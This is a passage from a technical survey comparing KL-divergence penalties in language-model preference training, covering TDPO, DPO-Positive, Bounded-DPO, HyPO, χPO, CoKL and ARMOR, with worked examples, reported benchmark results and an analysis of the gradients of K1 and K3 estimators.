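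4. The advantage is Q(h, z) minus the average of Q over the reference's next tokens. That average is −β KL( π_ref(· | h) ‖ π⋆(· | h) ) + β log Z(h). Subtracting it cancels Z(h) and leaves A(h, z) = β log( π⋆(z | h) / π_ref(z | h) ) + β KL( π_ref(· | h) ‖ π⋆(· | h) ).

The KL in the last step is forward because the advantage compares a token with the *reference's* average choice. Replace π⋆ with the trainable policy, and let S_w and S_l be the sums of these forward KLs along the chosen and rejected responses. The first version of the method, TDPO1, then uses the margin

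β(Δ_w − Δ_l) + β(S_w − S_l)

in place of DPO's β(Δ_w − Δ_l).

A token-level derivation doesn't have to produce this extra term. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues also derive DPO token by token, but they arrive at the ordinary loss. They assume that the optimal policy generates the rest of the response, whereas Zeng and colleagues assume that the reference policy does.

The plus sign in front of S_w is a problem because training to increase the margin also increases the policy's divergence from the reference along the chosen response. Suppose the reference is evenly split between two tokens and the chosen response contains the first. Raising that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to its log-ratio, but it adds 1.10 to the forward KL, because the other token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Most of the increase in the margin therefore comes from making the other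 token less likely. This can continue indefinitely, since the KL has no upper limit, even though the log-ratio can't exceed 0.69 here.

The second version, TDPO2, blocks this gradient. Its margin is

β(Δ_w − Δ_l) − αβ( S_l − sg(S_w) )

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the program computes S_w but treats it as a constant when updating the weights. S_w can still affect how strongly a pair counts, but training no longer tries to increase it. Zeng and colleagues set α, the strength of the new terms, to 0.5. On a film-review task, values of 1 or more made the reward hard to improve.

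S_l keeps its gradient because its sign makes it a penalty, so reducing the divergence along the rejected response increases the margin. In the two-token case, lowering a rejected token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.61β to DPO's margin. The same change adds only 1.35β in TDPO2, because the forward KL at that position is then 0.51.

This restraint is weak on tokens that are unlikely under the reference. As a rejected token's probability approaches zero, the KL term cancels a fraction αq of the incentive to lower it further, where q is the token's probability under the reference. At α = 0.5, that is 25% if q is 0.5, but only 0.5% if q is 0.01. The incentive never disappears, so TDPO2 slows the fall in the rejected response's probability but doesn't stop it. It also has no term that directly keeps the chosen response's probability from falling.

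Zeng and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic HH with Pythia 2.8B, after fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses. They measured entropy on 25 responses per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO2's accuracy advantage over DPO depends on which DPO result it is compared with. The TDPO paper reports an advantage of almost eight points, along with much more varied text. But Wang and colleagues, who introduced f-DPO, reported an accuracy of 67.19% for ordinary DPO with the same model and dataset, which would reduce the advantage to 0.14 points. The two papers report similar accuracies for forward KL, 54.71% and 54.30%, so the discrepancy is mainly in the DPO run. They may have measured accuracy differently, or the TDPO paper's DPO baseline may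 have been poorly tuned.

The entropy gain is harder to check, because the papers report entropy on different scales. TDPO1 also has much higher entropy than DPO, which is odd because its gradient on the chosen side removes alternatives. The rejected side may outweigh this effect, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test the two sides separately. TDPO did no better than DPO on average in the SparsePO experiments.

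*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the TDPO2 term to train a model that describes images. Removing the term raised the share of responses mentioning objects that weren't there from 4.92% to 6.08%, a difference of three or four responses in a test of 300. This is poor evidence for TDPO2, both because the difference is small and because the term has the opposite sign in the published formula, so minimising the loss would increase divergence on the rejected response.

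### Holding up the chosen response

A more direct remedy is to penalise any fall in the chosen response's probability. Pal and colleagues did this in 2024 with DPO-Positive, the method behind their Smaug models. In Cho and colleagues' notation, its margin is

β(Δ_w − Δ_l) − λβ max(0, −Δ_w)

The extra term is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference. Below that level, each nat of decline counts 1 + λ times. With λ = 5, the margin is 1.10β for policy 1 in the first table and 0.45β for policy 2, so policy 1 now has the lower loss. But the term doesn't strictly prevent the chosen response's probability from falling below its reference level. If policy 2 lowers the rejected response's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, its margin rises to 2.75β and it has the lower loss again.

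Another common remedy adds a supervised loss on the chosen response:

L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w | x)

Researchers sometimes describe this as adding forward KL, which is correct if the target is the data. Let p_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt. Then

KL( p_w ‖ π_θ ) = Σ_y p_w(y | x) log p_w(y | x) − Σ_y p_w(y | x) log π_θ(y | x)

The first sum doesn't depend on the policy, and the second, with its minus sign, is the average supervised loss. Minimising that loss therefore minimises the forward KL from the chosen data to the policy. To minimise the forward KL from the reference instead, one would have to compute the same loss on responses sampled from the reference.

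The supervised loss on chosen responses and forward KL to the reference can have very different targets. If the reference gives answers A and B equal probability but 80% of the chosen responses are A, the supervised loss pulls the policy towards 80% A, while forward KL pulls it towards 50%. Most preference datasets contain one chosen response per prompt, so the supervised loss on the training data is lowest when the policy gives that response a probability of one. Fine-tuning the reference on the chosen responses brings the targets closer but doesn't make them identical.

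The weight α is hard to set. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO gives each response's log-probability a gradient weight of 0.05. Setting α = 1 raises the chosen response's weight to 1.05, and the supervised part of that weight stays at 1 after DPO's part has shrunk. But at α = 0.1, policy 2 would still have a lower total loss than policy 1. These figures assume the supervised loss is summed over tokens. If it is averaged instead, α = 1 adds only 0.005 to the weight for a 200-token response.

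Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset. DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. DPO-Positive and DPO with an added supervised loss both made the chosen response more likely, but the supervised loss pushed that response's probability towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference, while DPO-Positive kept the policy close to it. A hundred passes is far more than usual, so the experiment shows the long-run effect of each loss more than its effect in a normal run.

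### Pushing less on the rejected response

Yan and colleagues' remedy, Flex-DPO, gives the two log-ratios separate weights:

margin = β₊Δ_w − β₋Δ_l

Making β₋ smaller than β₊ weakens the push on the rejected response. It also breaks DPO's derivation, which requires the same β for both responses so that the normalising constant cancels. With β₊ = 0.1 and β₋ = 0.08, the 33B model scored 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than with DPO on two mathematics tests, which is within the noise for tests of 1,000 to 2,000 problems. In a poetry task, performance got worse when β₋ fell below about 0.08. The researchers suggest that training then becomes too much like supervised fine-tuning. The best β₋ seems to depend on the task, since β₋ = 0.01 still beat DPO on mathematics.

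Cho and colleagues limit how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces π_θ(y_l | x) in the DPO loss with an equal mixture of the policy's probability and the reference's. Even if the policy never produces the rejected response, the mixture is still half the reference's probability, so suppressing that response can add at most 0.69β to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

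This also protects the chosen response indirectly. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. Policy 2 would have a slightly higher loss than the untrained reference. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

The table compares these methods on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

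| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in all three columns, but by less than a point each time. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly two points. DPO-Positive and the supervised loss each beat DPO in two columns and lost in the other, so these results don't show which anchor is better.

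In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty to both responses together. It grows as the sum of the two responses' probabilities moves away from its value under the reference, in either direction, so the policy can shift probability from the rejected response to the chosen one without penalty. To keep long responses from dominating, they use the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities instead of its total probability. This makes training more stable, but the sum no longer measures the share of probability on the two responses, so holding it constant doesn't ensure that unseen responses keep their share.

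They also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. The penalty mainly reduced these extreme falls, and it raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 20% in relative terms and its general benchmark results by more than 9%. If a few tokens cause most of the fall, a chosen response can become much less likely as an exact string while the model can still write something very similar.

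### Has anyone separated the two effects?

No published experiment seems to apply the same penalty to the chosen response alone and then to the rejected response alone, with everything else fixed. The comparison between TDPO1 and TDPO2 comes close, but TDPO2 both changes α and blocks the gradient on the chosen side.

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the rejected side. It trains models to answer questions about images and multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor that shrinks once the gap between the two responses is large enough. Removing this factor, which essentially turns the method into DPO, lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score from 89.22 to 86.89. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. The score on MMBench, a more general test, stayed at 0.830. The paper has no version that anchors only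 the chosen response.

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to preventing likelihood displacement. But under DPO, the chosen response's implicit reward ended at about +2, down from an earlier peak. At β = 0.1, this means that its log-probability was still 20 nats higher than under the reference. With their method the reward ended near +10, so both methods raised the chosen response's probability, theirs by a larger amount.

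The chosen and rejected sides would be hard to separate completely within a DPO loss because both responses share one margin. Scaling down the rejected term shrinks the margin, which increases the gradient on the chosen response. Flex-DPO and Bounded-DPO have the same complication. A clean test would need to apply a penalty outside the logistic function, at equal strength, to each response in turn.

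*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. It finds that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can become, while the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. This is a reason to make sure the chosen responses are good, but it doesn't show which response the penalty should act on.

It may be better to leave some pairs out than to apply a penalty to either response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work that scored each pair by how similar its two responses looked in the model's internal representations. Removing the pairs that this score flagged as problematic could reduce displacement more than adding a supervised loss did. However, two similar responses may differ in exactly the detail that people care about, and filtering discards that information.

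## What changes when the penalty is measured on sampled outputs?

Stored responses show how likely a policy is to produce them, but not how the policy distributes the rest of its probability. Samples from the policy do show this, and adding a KL penalty on such samples to DPO has kept models closer to the reference and improved their answers. However, the penalty still allows huge increases in the probability of outputs that the reference almost never produces, and it limits changes to wrong answers as well as right ones.

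### Three sources of text

Estimating reverse KL requires fresh responses from the policy throughout training, because the policy keeps changing. Estimating forward KL requires responses from the reference, which is frozen, so one set generated before training can serve for the whole run. A preference dataset generally isn't a sample from either model. Its responses may come from other models or people, and even if the reference generated them all, the dataset leaves out most of what the reference could produce.

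Let μ be the distribution that the stored responses came from. Averaging the log-ratio over them gives

E[ log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = KL( μ ‖ π_ref ) − KL( μ ‖ π_θ ), with y drawn from μ

This measures how much better the policy fits the dataset than the reference does. It can be zero for a policy that is very far from the reference, so it isn't a distance between the two.

Suppose the reference model produces answers A and B about half the time each, and answer C once in a million. The dataset compares only A and B, and people prefer A 63% of the time. The table shows two policies trained with DPO at β = 0.5.

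| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Contained policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.657 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Drifting policy | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.84 | 6.28 |

Both policies make A three times as likely as B. This fits the recorded preferences perfectly, so no policy can have a lower DPO loss. But the drifting policy gives answer C, which nobody has judged, half the time.

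Forward KL rises because A and B have lost half their probability, but it hardly depends on which outputs gained that probability. If C were a thousand times rarer under the reference, forward KL would stay at 0.84, but reverse KL would rise by another 3.5 nats.

The source of the samples also matters in practice. Ten responses from the drifting policy would almost certainly include C, but a thousand from the reference would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. In principle, one can estimate reverse KL from the reference's samples by weighting each one by π_θ/π_ref. But without C among the samples, the estimate here would be about −0.28, even though a true KL is never negative.

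### How much text must the reference cover?

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem as a difference between DPO and RLHF. It uses coverage, which limits how much more likely a response can be under a policy than under the distribution that supplied the data. Global coverage requires a limit C_glo on π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for every policy and every response. In the example above, C_glo is a million, because some policy could always answer C. For responses of several hundred tokens, it would be astronomically large. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference.

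They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample also has three responses, but the reference never produces the third. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for the other two that are each just 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, each probability is then e^(−0.1), or 0.905, times its optimal value, and the missing 9.5% has to go to the third response, which makes the reverse KL infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL would be finite, but the same small error can still move a lot of probability, such as 63% at β = 0.01.

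RLHF needs only local coverage, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. The KL is zero if the policy stays at the reference, and if rewards lie between −R and R, moving away can gain at most 2R. The reverse KL at the optimum is therefore at most 2R/β. DPO has no comparable limit, because its implicit reward can grow indefinitely on responses outside the dataset. RLHF's theoretical advantage thus comes from combining a bounded reward with a penalty on sampled outputs.

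The RLHF guarantee can still be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, so a policy could give half its probability to a response that the reference produces about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The result for DPO is also a worst case. It proves that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training will find one.

Moving probability to unseen responses can even improve a model. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which the model's score for the middle one is always the average of the other two. Suppose all three start equally likely and the dataset prefers the middle response to the first. Once DPO has raised the middle score to 1 above the first, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the dataset have become less likely, and the unseen third one has gained. If quality also rises from the first response to the third, the model has generalized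 correctly. If not, the shift is a serious error that the DPO loss doesn't reveal.

### Adding a sampled penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a penalty, λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), estimated on fresh responses from the policy. These responses need no preference labels because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. HyPO therefore needs neither the separate reward model used in RLHF nor the value network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

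They tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

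The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model diverged from the reference by at least 1.3 nats per token, which is a lot for a method whose derivation starts from a KL penalty. HyPO reduced the KL by 29% for the larger model and 40% for the smaller one. The gain in win rate was clear for the larger model and about two standard errors for the smaller one. PPO still did better than HyPO on the same task.

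With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the benefits were smaller. DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. The main results compare HyPO with only one DPO setting per model. A larger β might also have kept DPO closer to the reference, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from sampling and how much from a stronger penalty.

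### Is KL strong enough?

Even a sampled KL penalty may be too weak, because KL grows only with the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that offline training needs a penalty that grows with the ratio itself. The reason is how errors in the reward carry over from one distribution to another. Write

C^π = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference's outputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error on the policy's outputs to ε√C^π. An error of 0.01 could therefore grow to at most 0.011 for the contained policy in the first table, where C^π is 1.25, but to as much as 5 for the drifting policy, where C^π is 250,000. It would be hard to infer such a large difference from the reverse KL of 6.28.

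C^π equals one plus a multiple of the chi-squared divergence from the reference, so penalising chi-squared limits this error directly. The method, χPO, penalises chi-squared and KL together. It changes one line of DPO, replacing log u, where u = π_θ/π_ref, with

φ(u) = u + log u

With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under KL alone can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

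In the earlier example of wrongly rewarded nonsense, reverse KL at β = 0.05 gave the nonsense a probability of 0.62. The combined penalty gives it about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and leaves the two good responses at 0.83 and 0.17.

The same limit can also keep a good answer rare. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy is right almost every time under reverse KL, but only 1.8% of the time under the combined penalty. The limit makes sense when a high reward for a rare answer is probably a mistake, but not when a reliable program has checked the answer.

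χPO is guaranteed to come within ε of the expected reward of any chosen policy π, using a number of preference pairs roughly proportional to C^π/ε². For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, even if the policy worth learning is well covered. χPO can therefore nearly match the expected reward of any policy that the data covers well, without the risk that reward errors will make a badly covered policy look better.

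The guarantee requires a model that can represent the optimal policy. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, as in other analyses based on Bradley–Terry preferences. The best β depends on C^π, and the paper gives no way to choose that β from data.

Another assumption is that the implicit rewards stay within fixed limits on all responses, including those outside the dataset. In the first example, a policy with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.16 and 0.5 on A, B and C would fit the χPO loss perfectly, despite answering C half the time. The assumption excludes this policy because C's implicit reward would be about 250,000. In DPO, C's implicit reward would be only 6.6, so a similar limit might not exclude the policy. But χPO's loss, like DPO's, uses only stored pairs, and clipping the margin on those pairs doesn't limit the implicit rewards of other responses.

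The new function also changes how soon a pair stops affecting training. In DPO at β = 0.1, a chosen response whose log-probability rises by 5 nats gains 0.5 in implicit reward. In χPO it gains about 15, after which the pair has almost no further effect. In forward KL DPO, a pair instead stops affecting training once the rejected response becomes slightly less likely.

Another proposal adds a supervised loss to DPO, computed on samples from the reference model, which amounts to adding forward KL. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that this doesn't give the same guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Language models with fixed architectures don't satisfy this condition.

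One can instead sample outputs from the policy, score them with a reward model, and subtract β log(π_θ/π_ref) from each score. This doesn't need the assumption about implicit rewards, but like RLHF, it requires a separate reward model and sampling during training.

### Penalising only changes among correct answers

When a program can check answers, samples can also separate the changes a penalty should prevent from those it should allow. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL). Let Z be the probability that a model answers correctly, π⁺ its distribution over correct answers once the wrong ones have been removed, and π⁻ the same for wrong answers. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

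KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ) = KL( Z_ref ‖ Z_θ ) + Z_ref KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π_θ⁺ ) + (1 − Z_ref) KL( π_ref⁻ ‖ π_θ⁻ )

The first part compares how often the two models are right, treating each as a coin that lands on "correct" with probability Z. The other parts compare how the models spread their probability among correct answers and among wrong ones. CoKL penalises only KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π_θ⁺), the part for correct answers.

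In the earlier three-response example, the reference gives the bad answer 70% of the time. If training reduces that to 3% and keeps the two good answers in their original ratio, CoKL is zero, while the full forward KL is 1.85 nats, all of it from the change in how often the model is right.

The paper's theorem says how much correctness a full KL penalty costs. Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let q be the reference's probability of being right. The optimal policy is right with probability

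reverse KL: σ( log( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/β )

forward KL: ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ) / 2

Both values lie strictly between q and 1 for any positive β. The CoKL optimum is always correct and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers. With q = 0.3 and β = 1, the optimal policy is wrong 46% of the time under reverse KL and 45% under forward KL. At β = 0.1, these figures fall to 0.01% and 6.8%. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid a strong full penalty, but at the small values of β common in reinforcement learning, reverse KL barely reduces correctness at the optimum.

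The main experiment tested whether models kept their mathematical ability while learning to chat. Three Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on chat, with a reward model scoring their chat responses. During the chat stage, the penalties applied only to mathematics prompts, and each model's reference was its own copy from the end of the mathematics stage. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests, and the chat reward. "Correct replay" is a supervised loss on the reference's correct answers.

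| Penalty | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct replay | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
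| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

CoKL, full forward KL and correct replay all preserved much of the models' mathematical ability, with accuracies within about one point of each other for every model. CoKL's advantage is mainly in chat, where its reward was 5.1 points higher than that of correct replay for the smallest model but only 0.2 points higher for the largest. These results are stronger evidence for using the reference model's samples to prevent forgetting than for restricting the penalty to changes among correct answers.

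The theorem doesn't explain CoKL's advantage in this experiment, because it assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. The mathematics prompts had a penalty but no reward, so the full KL optimum on them is the reference model, with no loss of correctness. CoKL may instead have left the model's shared weights freer to change during chat training.

Reverse KL's result for the 4B model is also suspicious, because a penalty meant to preserve the model's mathematical ability left it far worse at mathematics than no penalty did. The researchers tuned β only on the 1.7B model, choosing 0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL. The failure at 4B may therefore come from unstable training or a bad β, so it is weak evidence about whether forward or reverse KL works better.

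### Bringing reference answers back into training

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a different failure of reverse KL when they trained a model past its best point. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its score on AIME 2024 problems peaked and began to fall, even though its training reward was still rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, with a KL penalty that used that checkpoint as the reference. The penalty only delayed the decline when β was between 0.001 and 0.1, and when β was 1 the score stopped falling but didn't improve.

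Increasing β greatly reduced reverse KL but reduced forward KL much less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy had collapsed onto a few solution patterns because reverse KL is mode-seeking. The measurements don't quite establish this, because forward KL also rises when a policy drops the reference's wrong answers, as CoKL's three-part formula shows. The direction of the penalty is also an unlikely cause. The main runs used GRPO's estimator, which has the gradient of forward KL, and another estimator with a reverse KL gradient failed in the same way.

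The source of the samples may be a better explanation, since both estimators used the policy's own responses. Once the policy has almost stopped producing a correct solution, the samples rarely include it, so in practice neither estimator can do much to restore it.

The policy normally generates all 16 responses to each prompt, but ARMOR replaces one with a correct answer from the reference model, called an anchor. A correct answer scores above its group's average, so training raises the probability of a solution that the reference model could already produce. This effect is stronger when most of the policy's own answers are wrong.

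ARMOR also replaces the policy's probability in the DAPO update with a mixture, απ_θ + (1 − α)π_ref. DAPO limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, normally to 28% above its previous value. The mixture raises this limit for tokens that are likely under the reference. With α = 0.9375, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.022, instead of 0.013, if its probability under the reference is 0.5.

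The table compares the best checkpoint before the decline with the best one after ARMOR training. Scores are percentages on two years of AIME problems and the AMC, an easier competition. QAE is another reinforcement learning method that the researchers combined with ARMOR.

| Model and method | Average accuracy, before → after | Pass@16, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 60.5 → 62.3 |
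| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 56.8 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 70.6 → 72.2 |

The tests of each component alone are more informative than these totals. Training with only the anchors stayed stable but levelled off at a lower score. With only the mixture, the score rose above 40% on AIME 2024 and then collapsed. The anchors therefore seem to keep training stable, while the mixture seems to raise the score further. QAE gives a zero training signal to about 80% of its samples, sometimes including the anchors, which may explain its smaller gain.

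The largest gain, with Qwen3-8B-Base, is weaker evidence about preserving old solutions, because the researchers reset the reference to the current policy at every step for the first 180 of 220 steps. The anchors during those steps were therefore correct answers from a very recent version of the same model. When the researchers kept resetting the reference throughout training, the gains eventually disappeared, which suggests that a fixed reference becomes important later.

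### Robots and images

Experiments outside language also suggest that the source of the outputs used to measure the KL matters as much as its direction. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots using preferences between pairs of movement sequences. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The reference policy had learned to imitate a large dataset of movements, so the researchers estimated forward KL on that dataset without generating new movements.

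Forward KL improved performance on all six tasks compared, by 15% to 75%. A DPO-style loss derived from reverse KL improved three tasks and made the other three worse by 34% to 89%. With no regularisation, performance fell on every task. In the two tasks where the researchers tracked likelihoods, the DPO-style loss made both preferred and rejected movements less likely, while forward KL kept their likelihoods fairly stable.

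Shan and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. The forward KL version had a separate penalty on a broad dataset, while the DPO-style loss used only the stored pairs and never measured reverse KL on the policy's own actions. The results are good evidence for an explicit penalty on text-like data from the reference's distribution, but they don't show that forward KL would beat a sampled reverse KL penalty.

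*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also used a forward KL loss on a fixed dataset, this time for image generators, but towards the distributions of preferred and rejected images instead of the reference. When the reference model had generated the images, the method scored 0.84 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, compared with 0.81 for a DPO-style loss. On rendering text, it scored 0.87 compared with 0.74. With images from elsewhere, it still had the best GenEval score, but training only on preferred images did better on several reward measures.

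### What the samples cost

Generating responses is often the slowest part of training, because the model produces them one token at a time. How much time measuring the penalty on sampled outputs adds depends on whether training would have generated those outputs anyway.

| Method | Extra text during training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, χPO | None | – |
| Forward KL for diffusion policies | None, reuses the imitation dataset | – |
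| HyPO | Policy responses at every update, without labels | – |
| ARMOR | Up to four reference attempts per prompt | About 25% more responses |
| Full reverse KL, mathematics prompts | Policy responses | 43% longer first step |
| Full forward KL, mathematics prompts | Reference responses | 51% longer first step |
| CoKL | Reference and policy responses | 58% longer first step |

The last three figures are for the first chat-training step of the 0.6B model and use GRPO without a penalty, which took 205 seconds, as the baseline. Much of the increase comes from adding mathematics prompts, whose long answers raised the average response from 929 tokens to 2,136 with CoKL. In ordinary RLHF, reverse KL would add much less time, because training already generates the policy's responses and the reference model only has to compute their probabilities. HyPO's samples also took little compute on TL;DR,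 at no more than 53 tokens each, but the same method would need far more for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer.

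## Should the penalty go in the reward or in the loss?

A training program can subtract its estimate of the KL from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The two methods give different gradients. For a reverse KL penalty, the simplest estimate gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward, but its gradient averages to zero when it is in the loss. GRPO's usual estimate goes in the loss, where it gives the gradient of a forward KL. Some developers who described their training as using reverse KL were therefore in effect using forward KL.

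### Estimating the KL from samples

Sequence-level KL is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum exactly, and training programs estimate it from the responses they sample. As before, ρ_t is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for the token at position t. Write r_t for the inverse ratio, π_ref/π_θ, so that ρ_t = −log r_t. The two most common estimates, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post, are

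K1_t = ρ_t

K3_t = ρ_t + r_t − 1

K1 and K3 both equal the token-level reverse KL when averaged over tokens that the policy samples. For K1, this is the definition. K3 adds r_t − 1 to K1, where r_t = π_ref/π_θ. The added term averages to zero because the mean of r_t over the vocabulary, weighted by π_θ, is Σ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1.

K1 can be negative for a single token, even though a KL never is. GRPO uses the K3 estimate, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these as K3's advantages.

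### Why a correct estimate can have a wrong gradient

The average of an estimate K depends on the policy's weights in two ways. The weights affect the value of K for each response, and they affect how often the policy produces that response. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇ E[K] = E[ ∇K ] + E[ K ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The gradient of E[K] is the sum of two terms, E[∇K] and E[K ∇ log π_θ]. Putting K in the loss gives only the first, because the program differentiates K on the sampled responses but can't differentiate through the sampling. Putting K in the reward gives only the second, because the program treats K as a constant. Each placement therefore gives the right gradient only if the term it leaves out is zero.

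Take a single token. The reference is frozen, so ∇ρ = ∇ log π_θ and ∇r = −r ∇ log π_θ. The four combinations are then:

- **K1 in the loss** gives E[∇ log π_θ] = Σ ∇π_θ = 0, because probabilities always sum to one. It adds noise but on average no penalty.
- **K1 in the reward** gives E[ρ ∇ log π_θ]. The missing term is zero, so this is the full gradient of reverse KL.
- **K3 in the loss** gives E[(1 − r) ∇ log π_θ] = −Σ π_ref ∇ log π_θ, which is the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).
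- **K3 in the reward** gives whatever is left. The two terms for K3 must add up to the reverse KL gradient, so this one is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

Over a whole response, K1 in the reward gives the sequence-level gradient, provided that each token's return includes the KL penalties on later tokens. K3 in the loss gives a token-level forward KL at prefixes sampled from the policy. A sequence-level forward KL would need prefixes sampled from the reference, and Tang and Munos point out that GRPO's version isn't part of the gradient of any established sequence-level divergence.

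### A choice between two tokens

Suppose the reference gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training has made A more likely. The table shows the average gradient of each penalty with respect to A's logit. A positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference, and a negative one moves it further away.

| Penalty | A at 0.6 | A at 0.9 | A at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.198 | 0.045 |
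| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | −0.445 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.490 |

If p is the policy's probability of A, the forward KL here is −0.5 log p − 0.5 log(1 − p) plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to the logit is p − 0.5, which gives the last row.

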